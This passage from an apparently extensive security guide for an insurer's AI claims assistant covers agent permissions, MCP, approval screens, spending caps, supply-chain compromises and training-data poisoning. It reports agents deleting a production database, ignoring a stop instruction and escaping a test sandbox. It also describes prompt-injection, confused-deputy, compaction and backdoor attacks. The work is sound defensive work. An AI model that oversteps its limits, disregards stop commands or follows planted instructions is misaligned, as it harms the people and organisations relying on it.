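The application has to let the model abstain. The redesigned assistant's form lists 12 kinds of damage, which forces the model to choose one even when the photo is blurred. Adding an "unclear" option and sending those claims to a handler would prevent some guesses.

A source check can catch invented rules. The model has to name the policy passage behind its answer and quote the relevant sentence. Code then confirms that the passage was in the context, carries the label for approved policy and contains the quotation word for word. The check can't catch a wrong interpretation of a real clause, so a handler should still review every refusal. A poisoned rule would also pass the quotation check, because the sentence is in the store. Only the label check can catch it, provided the attacker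 couldn't also set the label.

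## Limiting the permissions, actions and spending of AI agents

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it. In April 2026, a coding agent working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran into a credential problem and responded by sending a destructive command to the live system. The command erased the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports that recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup.

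The case shows all three parts of excessive agency, and each calls for a different control:

| Excess | At PocketOS | Control for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | An agent doing test work could delete databases | Offer only the tools for looking up records, saving drafts and paying claims |
| Too many permissions | Its access extended to the live system and the backups | Limit each tool's account to the claim that is open |
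| Too much autonomy | Nobody had to confirm the deletion | Send unusual payments to a person and stop all payments at a fixed total |

Any one of these controls could have prevented the loss. If the agent had lacked access to the live system, for example, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

### How common such damage is

Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a security company that sells products for controlling agents. They describe an agent at Amazon Web Services that caused an outage of about 13 hours by deleting part of a live environment to recreate it. In three other cases, agents caught in loops each ran up a bill of $47,000.

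Researchers counted 188 incidents in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an attacker, but the number is uncertain. Their three categories add up to 218, and they don't explain the difference. A language model did the initial sorting, which the researchers then reviewed. Some cases are complaints that users filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Another is a publicly accessible database of Sears customers, which seems more like a configuration error than something an agent did. The examples show that such damage happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents were running.

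Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that OWASP's list for agentic applications covers some of these failures but treats them as edge cases. The insurer's threat model should therefore include a separate entry for an agent that makes a costly mistake while trying to finish its task.

### The confused deputy

A permission check can pass even when the request originated with someone who lacks permission. The claims assistant is allowed to open Mr Baum's record, so the database returns it even if a line in Ms Adler's email prompted the request. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, because Ms Adler is using its authority to do something she isn't allowed to do herself. To prevent this, the database has to check both which program sent the request and whose claim it is working on.

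Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act in a user's accounts, had this weakness twice in 2026. Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data* describes how another extension, with no special permissions, could make Claude steal private files and send emails. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks.

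In July, the security company Manifold Security showed that another extension could still start nine built-in tasks, including reading Gmail and changing sales records, if it could run code on Claude's website. Claude for Chrome starts these tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. TechRadar reports that browsers mark simulated clicks as untrusted, and that the flaw was still present in version 1.0.80 on 7 July. The severity score was 7.7 out of 10 because the user still had to approve the task by default, but it rose to 9.6 for users who had switched off approval. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts this among four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days, including one that used poisoned memory.

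Anthropic's fixed list limited what an attacker could request but not who could make requests. The insurer needs to control both, and should let handlers install only approved extensions in the browser they use for claims.

### Access for one agent and one task

The following measures limit an agent whether it is following an attacker or making its own mistake. The details are illustrative.

| Measure | At the insurer | How an assessor can check |
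|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Each agent has its own account and never uses a handler's login | Pick a payment and trace it to one agent, person and claim |
| Short-lived credentials | Opening a claim creates a token (a temporary digital key) for that claim, valid for ten minutes | Try the token on another claim, and again after 11 minutes |
| Narrow tools | The tool pays a given claim and can't run database commands | Look for tools that accept free-form commands |
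| Checks outside the model | The payment system enforces the limits | Send it a forbidden request directly |
| Isolated execution | Attachments open in an environment without passwords, which the system wipes after each claim | Search it for passwords and files from earlier claims |
| Limited network access | The assistant can reach the model provider and three internal services | Try to reach any other address, inside or outside the company |
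| Reversible actions | Payments wait an hour before they leave the bank | Cancel a test payment during that hour |
| A way to stop | One switch cancels all tokens and holds waiting payments | Use it during a test and count the payments that still go out |

Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* explains that a stolen 24-hour token can work all day, even after the user changes their password, while a five-minute token works for five minutes at most. But an agent that follows a hidden instruction doesn't need to steal a token, because the application gives it a new one for each task. Only restricting that token to one claim limits what the agent can do with it.

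Isolation takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability needs configuring, a bigger burden for a coding agent than for an assistant with three tools. Isolation can also fail. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) cites OpenAI's July disclosure that agents had escaped an isolated internal test and reached the open internet.

An agent's stop switch must work even when the model doesn't follow instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

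### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other programs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. A program called an MCP server provides the tools. The agent's application requests a list of them from the server, with names, descriptions and required inputs, and passes the list to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends the request to the server.

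The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, released on 28 July 2026, leaves much of the security to developers. MCP's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to check inputs, control access and limit how often anyone can call a tool, but it only recommends that a person be able to see a call's inputs and refuse it before it runs. A product that supports MCP may therefore offer no human approval.

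Attackers can exploit tool descriptions because the model reads them as part of its context. A malicious server can hide an instruction in a description or describe a deletion tool as harmless. The specification requires applications to distrust labels describing a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. Descriptions written without malice can also lead software to misclassify tools. When Yan had a model sort ordinary tools by their descriptions, a rule to block one kind of action would have missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have covered.

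A server can also change its tools at any time, even after someone has approved them. The application can store a digital fingerprint of each tool's name, description and inputs, and block the tool if the fingerprint changes. This check won't detect changes to the code behind the tool, so the insurer should run the server for its payment tool itself.

Over-broad tokens are a third danger. If a server accepts a token issued for another service and passes it on, the caller can bypass the server's checks, and the logs may show the wrong identity. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids this. It also describes a confused deputy attack on servers that connect many applications to an outside service under a single identity. The service keeps a record of the user's earlier consent, so it may give an attacker's application access without asking the user again. The server must obtain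 consent for each application separately and show the user the application's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the token.

The July revision removed some older weaknesses. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that a server can now prompt a user only while it is handling a request from that user's application. The protocol also no longer tracks sessions, so a server that needs to remember something gives the model a reference, such as a shopping basket number, to include in later calls. Akamai, which sells security services, warns that this leaves more for developers to secure. A server must not treat knowing a reference as proof of identity. If hidden text makes the claims assistant request claim 8813 while it is working on 8812, the server must refuse.

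Reviewing servers one at a time isn't enough either. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote in March that the risk depends on the mix of tools in a session. A handler who added a web search tool to the claims assistant could give it a new way to send data out, even if the tool was safe by itself.

### When human approval helps

Human approval helps most when the reviewer can see something the agent missed and has time to think about it. The approval screen often leaves out the necessary information. Suppose a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a hidden instruction makes it copy the raw invoices into the report. When the agent asks to send the report to the auditor, the request looks harmless because it doesn't show the invoices.

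Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
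| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last screen did better than the full log, but the data are also compatible with no difference. Even with that screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. If the insurer's handlers took 33 seconds over each of 10,000 payments, they would need about 92 hours a month.

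The volunteers also made only 12 decisions each. Fatigue made matters worse in the study of 1,053 testers who mostly approved a dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic's customers approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of its coding agent's plans. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

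Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking for approval.

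In Yan's experiment, letting users set rules in advance stopped fewer actions that went beyond an agent's task than two other forms of supervision did. The experiment had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. In a second group, a model handled routine actions and passed the rest to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task, and users blocked 53.9 per cent of them. A third group first set rules to allow, ask about or never permit four kinds of action, and only about 40 per cent of the seven were blocked.

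Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so most left the decision to the user. When the software asked, people in this group approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Yan added extra participants to this group after the initial random assignment, and no real money or data was at stake, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real use. Even so, an "ask" rule can't protect users who then approve an excessive action.

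*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a better division of work. Code blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends only the remainder to a person, depending on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. The insurer could always block changes to bank details, allow the assistant to save drafts, and let routine payments through up to a daily limit. Handlers would then review only unusual payments, on a screen that shows:

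- the rule that applies, in its original words
- the exact amount and bank account, taken from the payment system and not from the model's summary
- the consequence, such as "Ms Adler will receive 480 euros, her third payment this year"
- the invoice and other evidence, with anything missing clearly marked
- whether the insurer can get the money back, and until when.

If the amount or account changes after approval, the payment needs new approval. An assessor can check whether handlers read the screen by adding a few obviously wrong test payments to the queue each month and counting how many the handlers refuse.

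### Limiting the total loss

Because nothing yet limits the number of payments, the total loss depends on how soon someone notices a problem. At 500 euros a payment, ten payments an hour and six hours to detection, the assistant could lose:

500 × 10 × 6 = 30,000 euros

A daily cap of 2,000 euros would limit losses to that amount per day, however quickly the payments went out. It has to cover all the agents together, or a second agent would double the loss. The system also has to subtract each payment from the remaining allowance before sending it, because several simultaneous payments could otherwise each fit within the allowance but together exceed it. If the cap resets at midnight, an attack that runs from 11 pm to 1 am could take 4,000 euros. Applying the cap to total spending over the previous 24 hours avoids this.

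The 2,000-euro daily cap would suit a trial, but not full operation. In the redesigned assistant, about 7,000 claims a month, or 233 a day, could go through without a handler. At an average of 300 euros each, they would total 70,000 euros a day, and the cap would let through only about six of them. An attacker could also use up the cap with four false claims and delay everyone else's. At full volume, the insurer could have someone check a sample before releasing each further batch of money. It could also allow each customer only one automatic payment a month, which would seldom inconvenience an honest claimant.

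The same reasoning applies to model usage. Suppose each call to the model costs 1 cent and an agent caught in a loop makes 100 calls a minute. From 6 pm on Friday to 8 am on Monday, it would cost 3,720 euros, nearly twice the insurer's usual monthly bill of 2,000 euros. A limit of 20 calls per message would stop the loop after 20 cents. If that limit failed, a daily limit of 150 euros, a little over twice normal use, would cap the cost from Friday to Monday at 600 euros. Both limits must stop the calls automatically, because a warning email might go unread until Monday.

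### Limits based on past behaviour

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives some of an agent's limits from past tasks. Before a task starts, a model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as the permitted recipient or a maximum of three emails. The system adds a list of tools that similar tasks needed. It also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something and the amount of text processed, normally at the level that 95 per cent of past tasks stayed below. Ordinary code then checks every tool call and keeps a running total.

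Running totals can catch harm that no single action reveals. For example, an agent may have permission to restart a service, but a hidden instruction could make it do so repeatedly until nobody can use the service. On the AgentDyn benchmark, attacks succeeded 53.7 per cent of the time without a defence. Explicit limits on single actions reduced this to 22.4 per cent, and limits on totals to 9.1 per cent. The tool list and the thresholds reduced it to 1.4 per cent. On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, the complete system reduced attack success only from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent, although agents under attack completed slightly more of their tasks with the system than without it.

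RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, a web page the user had requested was missing. Undefended agents responded unsafely in 83.3 per cent of runs, for example by trying addresses nobody had asked for, while agents with RATION never did. PocketOS lost its database in a similar way, when an agent tried to work around an obstacle.

An agent can exceed these thresholds, however. When it reaches one, the system prompts it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half, so a threshold of 10 calls becomes 15, then 22.5, then almost 34. That may be reasonable for searches, but payments need a fixed cap. False alarms are also inherent in this design. If 5 per cent of the insurer's 40,000 monthly messages exceeded a threshold, there would be 2,000 interruptions a month, too many to send to a person.

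Adaptive attacks raised the attacks' success rate in DTap's telecom tasks from 6.4 to as much as 15.7 per cent, mainly through altered tool descriptions. The rate fell to 1.2 per cent once the system restored the approved descriptions, which supports fingerprinting MCP tools. Most of the researchers work for Perplexity, an AI company. The system learned from past tasks taken from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, whereas a new product would have less relevant experience to learn from.

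### When a summary replaces the user's words

Permissions that come from the user's request are only as reliable as the record of that request. When a conversation no longer fits in an agent's context, the application has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the application inserted the summary as if the user had written it.

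Summarizing an agent's conversation can turn an attacker's text into an apparent request from the user. In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much she spent in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent, which writes an agent's permissions from the user's request, blocks the payment. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. At the next request, Progent treats the summary as the user's words and permits the payment.

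The attack also works without a planted instruction. In another test, the user had named an account for the rent, and a planted notice stated a different one. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59 per cent with another. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it. Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to write new permissions for every request instead of once per session, because agents with fixed permissions completed only 12 per cent of later tasks, compared with 68 per cent when permissions were rewritten for each request.

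One solution gives the agent a summary but gives the permission system only the user's messages, each with a cryptographic code that the application attached when the message arrived. If a message is missing or altered, the agent gets no permissions. With this protection, none of the attacks succeeded in 40 test tasks. It can't help when the user asks the agent to pay whatever account a document names, because the user's message then contains nothing that would distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

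The redesigned claims assistant avoids both problems by starting each claim with an empty context and taking the bank account from the customer's record. If the insurer later adds an assistant that handlers talk to all day, an assessor can force a compaction during a test and compare what the assistant is allowed to do before and after.

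## Checking models, training data and software from outside suppliers

Limits on the payment tool work only if the code that enforces them is genuine, and the insurer didn't write most of the code it runs. It also rents its main model. Suppose it downloads a second, much smaller open model, which turns policy passages into embeddings on the insurer's own server. (This and the insurer's other details below are illustrative.)

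| Component | What the insurer can check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The version name, and how the model does on the insurer's own tests | The training data and the provider's security |
| Downloaded model | The file's format, publisher and contents | That nobody trained a hidden behaviour into it |
| Dataset | Its source, and a sample of the examples | All the examples that nobody read |
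| Software library | Its version, signature and known flaws | Its maintainers, and everyone whose code they use |
| Someone else's tool server | The tools' names, descriptions and inputs | The code behind them |
| Prompt template | The whole text, by reading it | Very little, if the insurer keeps its own copy |

### Model files that run code

Some file formats can hold commands as well as a model's weights, which are only numbers. The best known is pickle, which Python programmers use to save objects. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that a pickle file is a series of small instructions for rebuilding the object, and that anyone who controls them can make the computer run other code during loading. If the insurer loaded a malicious embedding model in this format, the attacker's code would run before the insurer could test the model's output.

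Pickle is still common. *PickleFuzzer* cites research showing that monthly downloads from pickle model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Pickle files may not end in .pkl. When *PickleBall* (2025) counted formats on the site, it also treated files ending in .bin, .pt and .pth as pickle.

The simplest protection is to use a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and a description of their layout but no commands. The insurer should also refuse to run any scripts that come with the model, because a repository with safe weights can still contain unsafe code. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the insurer can restrict what the file may do while loading. *Beyond F1* (2026) mentions two ways to do this, PyTorch's "weights_only" setting and PickleBall, which enforces a loading policy.

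Scanners look for dangerous instructions in model files. *DITTO* (2026) found that existing scanners were inaccurate and introduced one that caught every malicious file in its developers' own test set and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of harmless ones. However, attackers can also run a public scanner and keep changing a file until it passes. Scanning a file also doesn't show what the model learned in training.

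### What each check proves

A file's hash, its digital fingerprint, changes whenever the file does. A signer vouches for a particular file by signing it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe format | Loading the weights runs no code from the file | Who made the model and how it behaves |
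| Scan | The scanner recognised nothing dangerous | New tricks, and how the model behaves |
| Hash | The file is identical to the one somebody recorded | Whether the recorded file was any good |
| Signature | The file is unchanged since someone with the signing key signed it | Whether the signer was honest, careless or hacked |

The insurer should record its own hash of each file when it tests the file, then check the file against that hash before each deployment. A hash published next to the download is weaker evidence because an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash.

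### A signed release that stole passwords

LiteLLM is open-source software that connects applications to models from many providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, points out that it therefore holds some of the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. In October 2026, an attacker got malicious code into an official release:

1. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company noticed and removed the file, but never revoked the key.
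2. In October, the attacker used the key to get into the tool. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the release to three stolen access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code.
3. The attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it, according to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*.
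4. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0.
5. On customers' machines, the malware started with every Python program. It collected cloud passwords and the keys to customers' model providers.
6. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach.

The package was on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, for less than two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in that time.

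Revoking the key in May would have stopped the attack at step 2, and requiring approval from a second person, on a device the attacker couldn't reach, would have stopped it at step 3. LiteLLM's customers controlled neither safeguard, but they could have protected themselves by pinning (installing only an exact version they had already chosen) and by waiting a few days before adopting a new version, though one day would have been enough here.

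Pinning has to specify a hash, not just a label. Cornelißen notes that labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected container images (ready-to-run packages of the software) for about an hour after the PyPI package was gone. Customers who chose the "stable" label may have thought it was the cautious option.

Checking the signature wouldn't have helped, because it was valid. LiteLLM had started signing its container images after an earlier attack in March. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker in March seemed to have bypassed the official release process and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. A signature can expose that kind of forgery, but the October attacker used the official process. In November, LiteLLM switched to signing without a stored key. Attackers now have one less key to steal, but they could still sign malware by hijacking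 the release system.

The March attack is also good evidence for pinning. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image pinned the versions of its components, while people who installed LiteLLM without naming a version could receive the malware. LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, but Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports about three hours. The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's release system, so the insurer should pin its security tools too.

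Waiting is risky when a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. The insurer needs a way to install those versions quickly, with a named person who reads what changed. It can also install fewer libraries. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM was unaffected because it called Mistral's service directly and had never installed the package.

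### Abandoned model names

Pinning matters for models as well, because someone else can take over a model's name. On Hugging Face, that name combines the author's name and the model's, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after an author deleted their account, anyone could register the author's name and upload a different model under the old full name. Every program that requested the model by name would then download the new one.

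Deleting an account causes a visible failure, because its models are missing until someone else registers the name. A transfer is harder to notice because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, customers' programs keep working. But if the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the stranger's model.

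Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered the abandoned account names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the environments that ran the models. Google's environment was a container with limited permissions. Google now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment.

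The insurer can avoid the problem by copying the embedding model into its own storage and loading only the copy whose hash it recorded. An assessor can search the code for any model the application still fetches by name from a public site.

### Poisoned training data

A model from the right publisher, in a safe format and with a valid signature, can still contain a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one without breaking into the publisher's systems, because models learn from web pages that anyone can write.

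Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

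The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents in models of every size tested, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data. An attacker would have needed 260 million tokens to control 0.1 per cent of the data, a share assumed in earlier research.

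Other harmful behaviours may be harder to plant. Producing gibberish after a phrase is very simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more documents. They also measured the gibberish straight after pretraining, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and didn't test whether it would persist through that training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

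*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined whether an attacker could get documents into the training data by posting comments on websites. It estimated that a comment had a 0.13 per cent chance of being included. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor, one that would make an agent that types commands into a terminal download and run an attacker's script whenever it met the trigger. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters, poisoning only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. Many of the poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes but stated the rule linking the trigger to the command.

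The backdoor survived training on clean data. When 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a victim's computer. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to plant, the rate was 10.5 per cent. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4 per cent. This figure is rough because it comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents had a rate of only 0.8 per cent.

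The attack could produce the harmful action, but producing it reliably took far more than 250 documents. The tests used small models. Attack success rose with model size, so larger commercial models could be more vulnerable, but nobody has shown this at their scale.

An ordinary quality test would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, and a clean one averaged 58.3 per cent. The most useful protection is therefore to limit what the model can do. In the redesigned claims assistant, a backdoored model could still enter a false amount in the form, but it could not run commands because it would have no terminal.

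### Fine-tuning on company data

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on 20,000 old claims letters so that the model's drafts sound more like those of its staff. The model may memorise parts of the letters, including names and bank details. Search permissions can't stop it from revealing them, because every handler's request goes to the same weights. The insurer should remove personal details from the letters before training. It can also add a few invented customers to the training data, then test whether the trained model will complete their details when given only a name.

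Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues whose title says fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". The insurer should therefore run the same safety and injection tests on the original and tuned models and compare the results.

A large set of clean training examples does little to protect a model from a few hundred poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

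Adding clean data to poisoned data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tried to teach models to answer Michael in German without changing their answers to control prompts. Gemma 3 4B didn't learn this from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, whereas Qwen3 8B learned it from 500 mixed with 100,000 clean ones. In one series of runs with 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent, even with 400,000 clean examples. With fewer poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the effect. The threshold differs between models, so the insurer can't assume any particular number is safe. It should train only on text its own employees wrote and leave out the claimants' side of the correspondence.

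Some backdoors appear only after a model is compressed. Companies often quantise models, storing the weights with less precision to save memory. Batzolis and colleagues warn that a model may seem harmless at full precision but behave differently once quantised. Merging a clean model with a compromised one can also carry over a backdoor. The insurer should test the exact file it will run, after any compression or merging, and record that file's hash.

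### Terms to agree with a model provider

The insurer can't scan or hash a hosted model, so it has to rely on the contract for some of its assurance. The periods in the table are only suggestions.

| Subject | What to get in writing | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data use and retention | Whether the provider trains on the insurer's data, what it logs, for how long and who can read it | The answer covers training but not logs |
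| Version pinning | A dated model version that won't change, and the earliest date the provider may withdraw it | Only a name that always points to the newest model |
| Notice of changes | 90 days' notice before a replacement, so that the insurer can retest | The notice doesn't cover changes to filters |
| Incident notification | A deadline in hours, which also applies to the provider's subcontractors | The provider reports only confirmed leaks of personal data |
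| Test results | Prompt injection results for the exact version, with the type of attack and number of attempts | Results for an older model |
| Exit terms | Export of the insurer's data and tuned models, and a date for deleting all copies, including backups | Deletion "on request" with no date |

A small insurer may have to accept a large provider's standard terms, but it can still decide what data to send. For example, code can remove bank details from an email before the email goes to the model, since the payment component takes the account number from the customer's record.

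### An AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists everything in a piece of software, including the components inside other components. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on the minimum information an AI bill of materials should contain. It sorts this information into seven groups: the bill of materials itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

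A shortened bill for the claims assistant might look like this:

| Component | Version | Source | Hash | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Dated version from the contract | Model provider | Unknown | Reads claimants' emails; provider keeps logs for 30 days |
| Embedding model | Copy of 3 March | Hugging Face | Recorded | Safetensors; no scripts |
| Policy documents | Edition 14 | Claims department | Recorded | No personal data |
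| PDF library | 4.2.1 | Open-source project | Recorded | Opens strangers' files |
| System prompt | 31 | Insurer | Recorded | No passwords |
| Payment tool | 2.3 | Insurer | Recorded | Can start payments of up to 500 euros |

The main model's hash is "unknown" because the insurer has never had the file. Under the G7 guidelines, authors should state this openly, which also helps an assessor see where the insurer relies on what the provider tells it.

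The bill is most useful on a day like 21 October, when an insurer with a complete one could have searched it for LiteLLM 1.107.0 and known within minutes whether to replace its passwords. A complete bill must list indirect components, because in March some people received LiteLLM only as part of another package. The insurer should also keep old versions of the bill, since the current one won't show a component that ran for two hours last week.

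The G7 group says a bill of materials does not provide enough security unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The group also considered a field for how autonomously a system acts, but left it out. The insurer should add this field, because otherwise the bill might not show whether the assistant pays claims by itself or waits for a handler.

Batzolis and colleagues add that someone can forge a bill, and that a very detailed one can help an attacker choose a target. The insurer should sign its bill and share the full version only with those who need it. An assessor can test the bill by listing what is installed on one of the assistant's servers and checking for anything the bill leaves out.

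## Testing before release

A bill of materials lists the claims assistant's parts, but the insurer also has to find out how they behave together when a dishonest claimant writes in. ETSI's standard requires tests before deployment but sets no pass mark for resisting attacks, so the insurer has to choose its own. (The insurer's tests and figures below are illustrative.)

### Planning the tests

The team should plan its tests from the threat model, or it may test only what its tools happen to cover.

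1. Write at least one test for each risk and each entry point. To test whether a reply can disclose another customer's record, testers could hide instructions in an email, a photo, an invoice and the description of an old claim.
2. Test the whole application, with the prompts, tools, permissions and filters that it will have after release.
3. Count an attack as successful if it does harm, such as moving money. A model that announces a payment to a stranger has done no harm if the payment system refuses it.
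4. Set the pass marks and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result. A team with a deadline can easily decide that 3 per cent is acceptable after measuring 3 per cent.
5. Include ordinary claims. An assistant that refused every request would pass every attack test.
6. After a fix, repeat the attacks that worked, try new ones and rerun the ordinary claims. The fix may only have taught the application to recognise the old wording.

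Teams often skip the second step. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* observes that much AI testing focuses on models, although connecting a model to existing data and processes adds more points of failure. EchoLeak, for example, depended on an approved Microsoft Teams address that a test of the model alone would not have included. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, published a fuller set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications in January 2026, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*.

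### Four kinds of testing

| Kind | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security testing | Excess permissions, exposed passwords, outdated libraries | Harm that hidden text causes through permitted actions |
| Automated attack suite | Known attacks, and old weaknesses that return after a change | Attacks that depend on how this insurer handles claims |
| Expert red teaming, in which people play the attacker | New attacks, and combinations of small weaknesses | Rare failures, because a few people can try only so much |
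| Independent assessment | Mistakes that the whole team shares | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Automated test suites are easy to repeat. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools, including garak, which scans a model for known weaknesses, and Promptfoo, which can run whenever developers change the code.

A test suite that finds thousands of successful attacks may have found only variations on a few techniques. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. Researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40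 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

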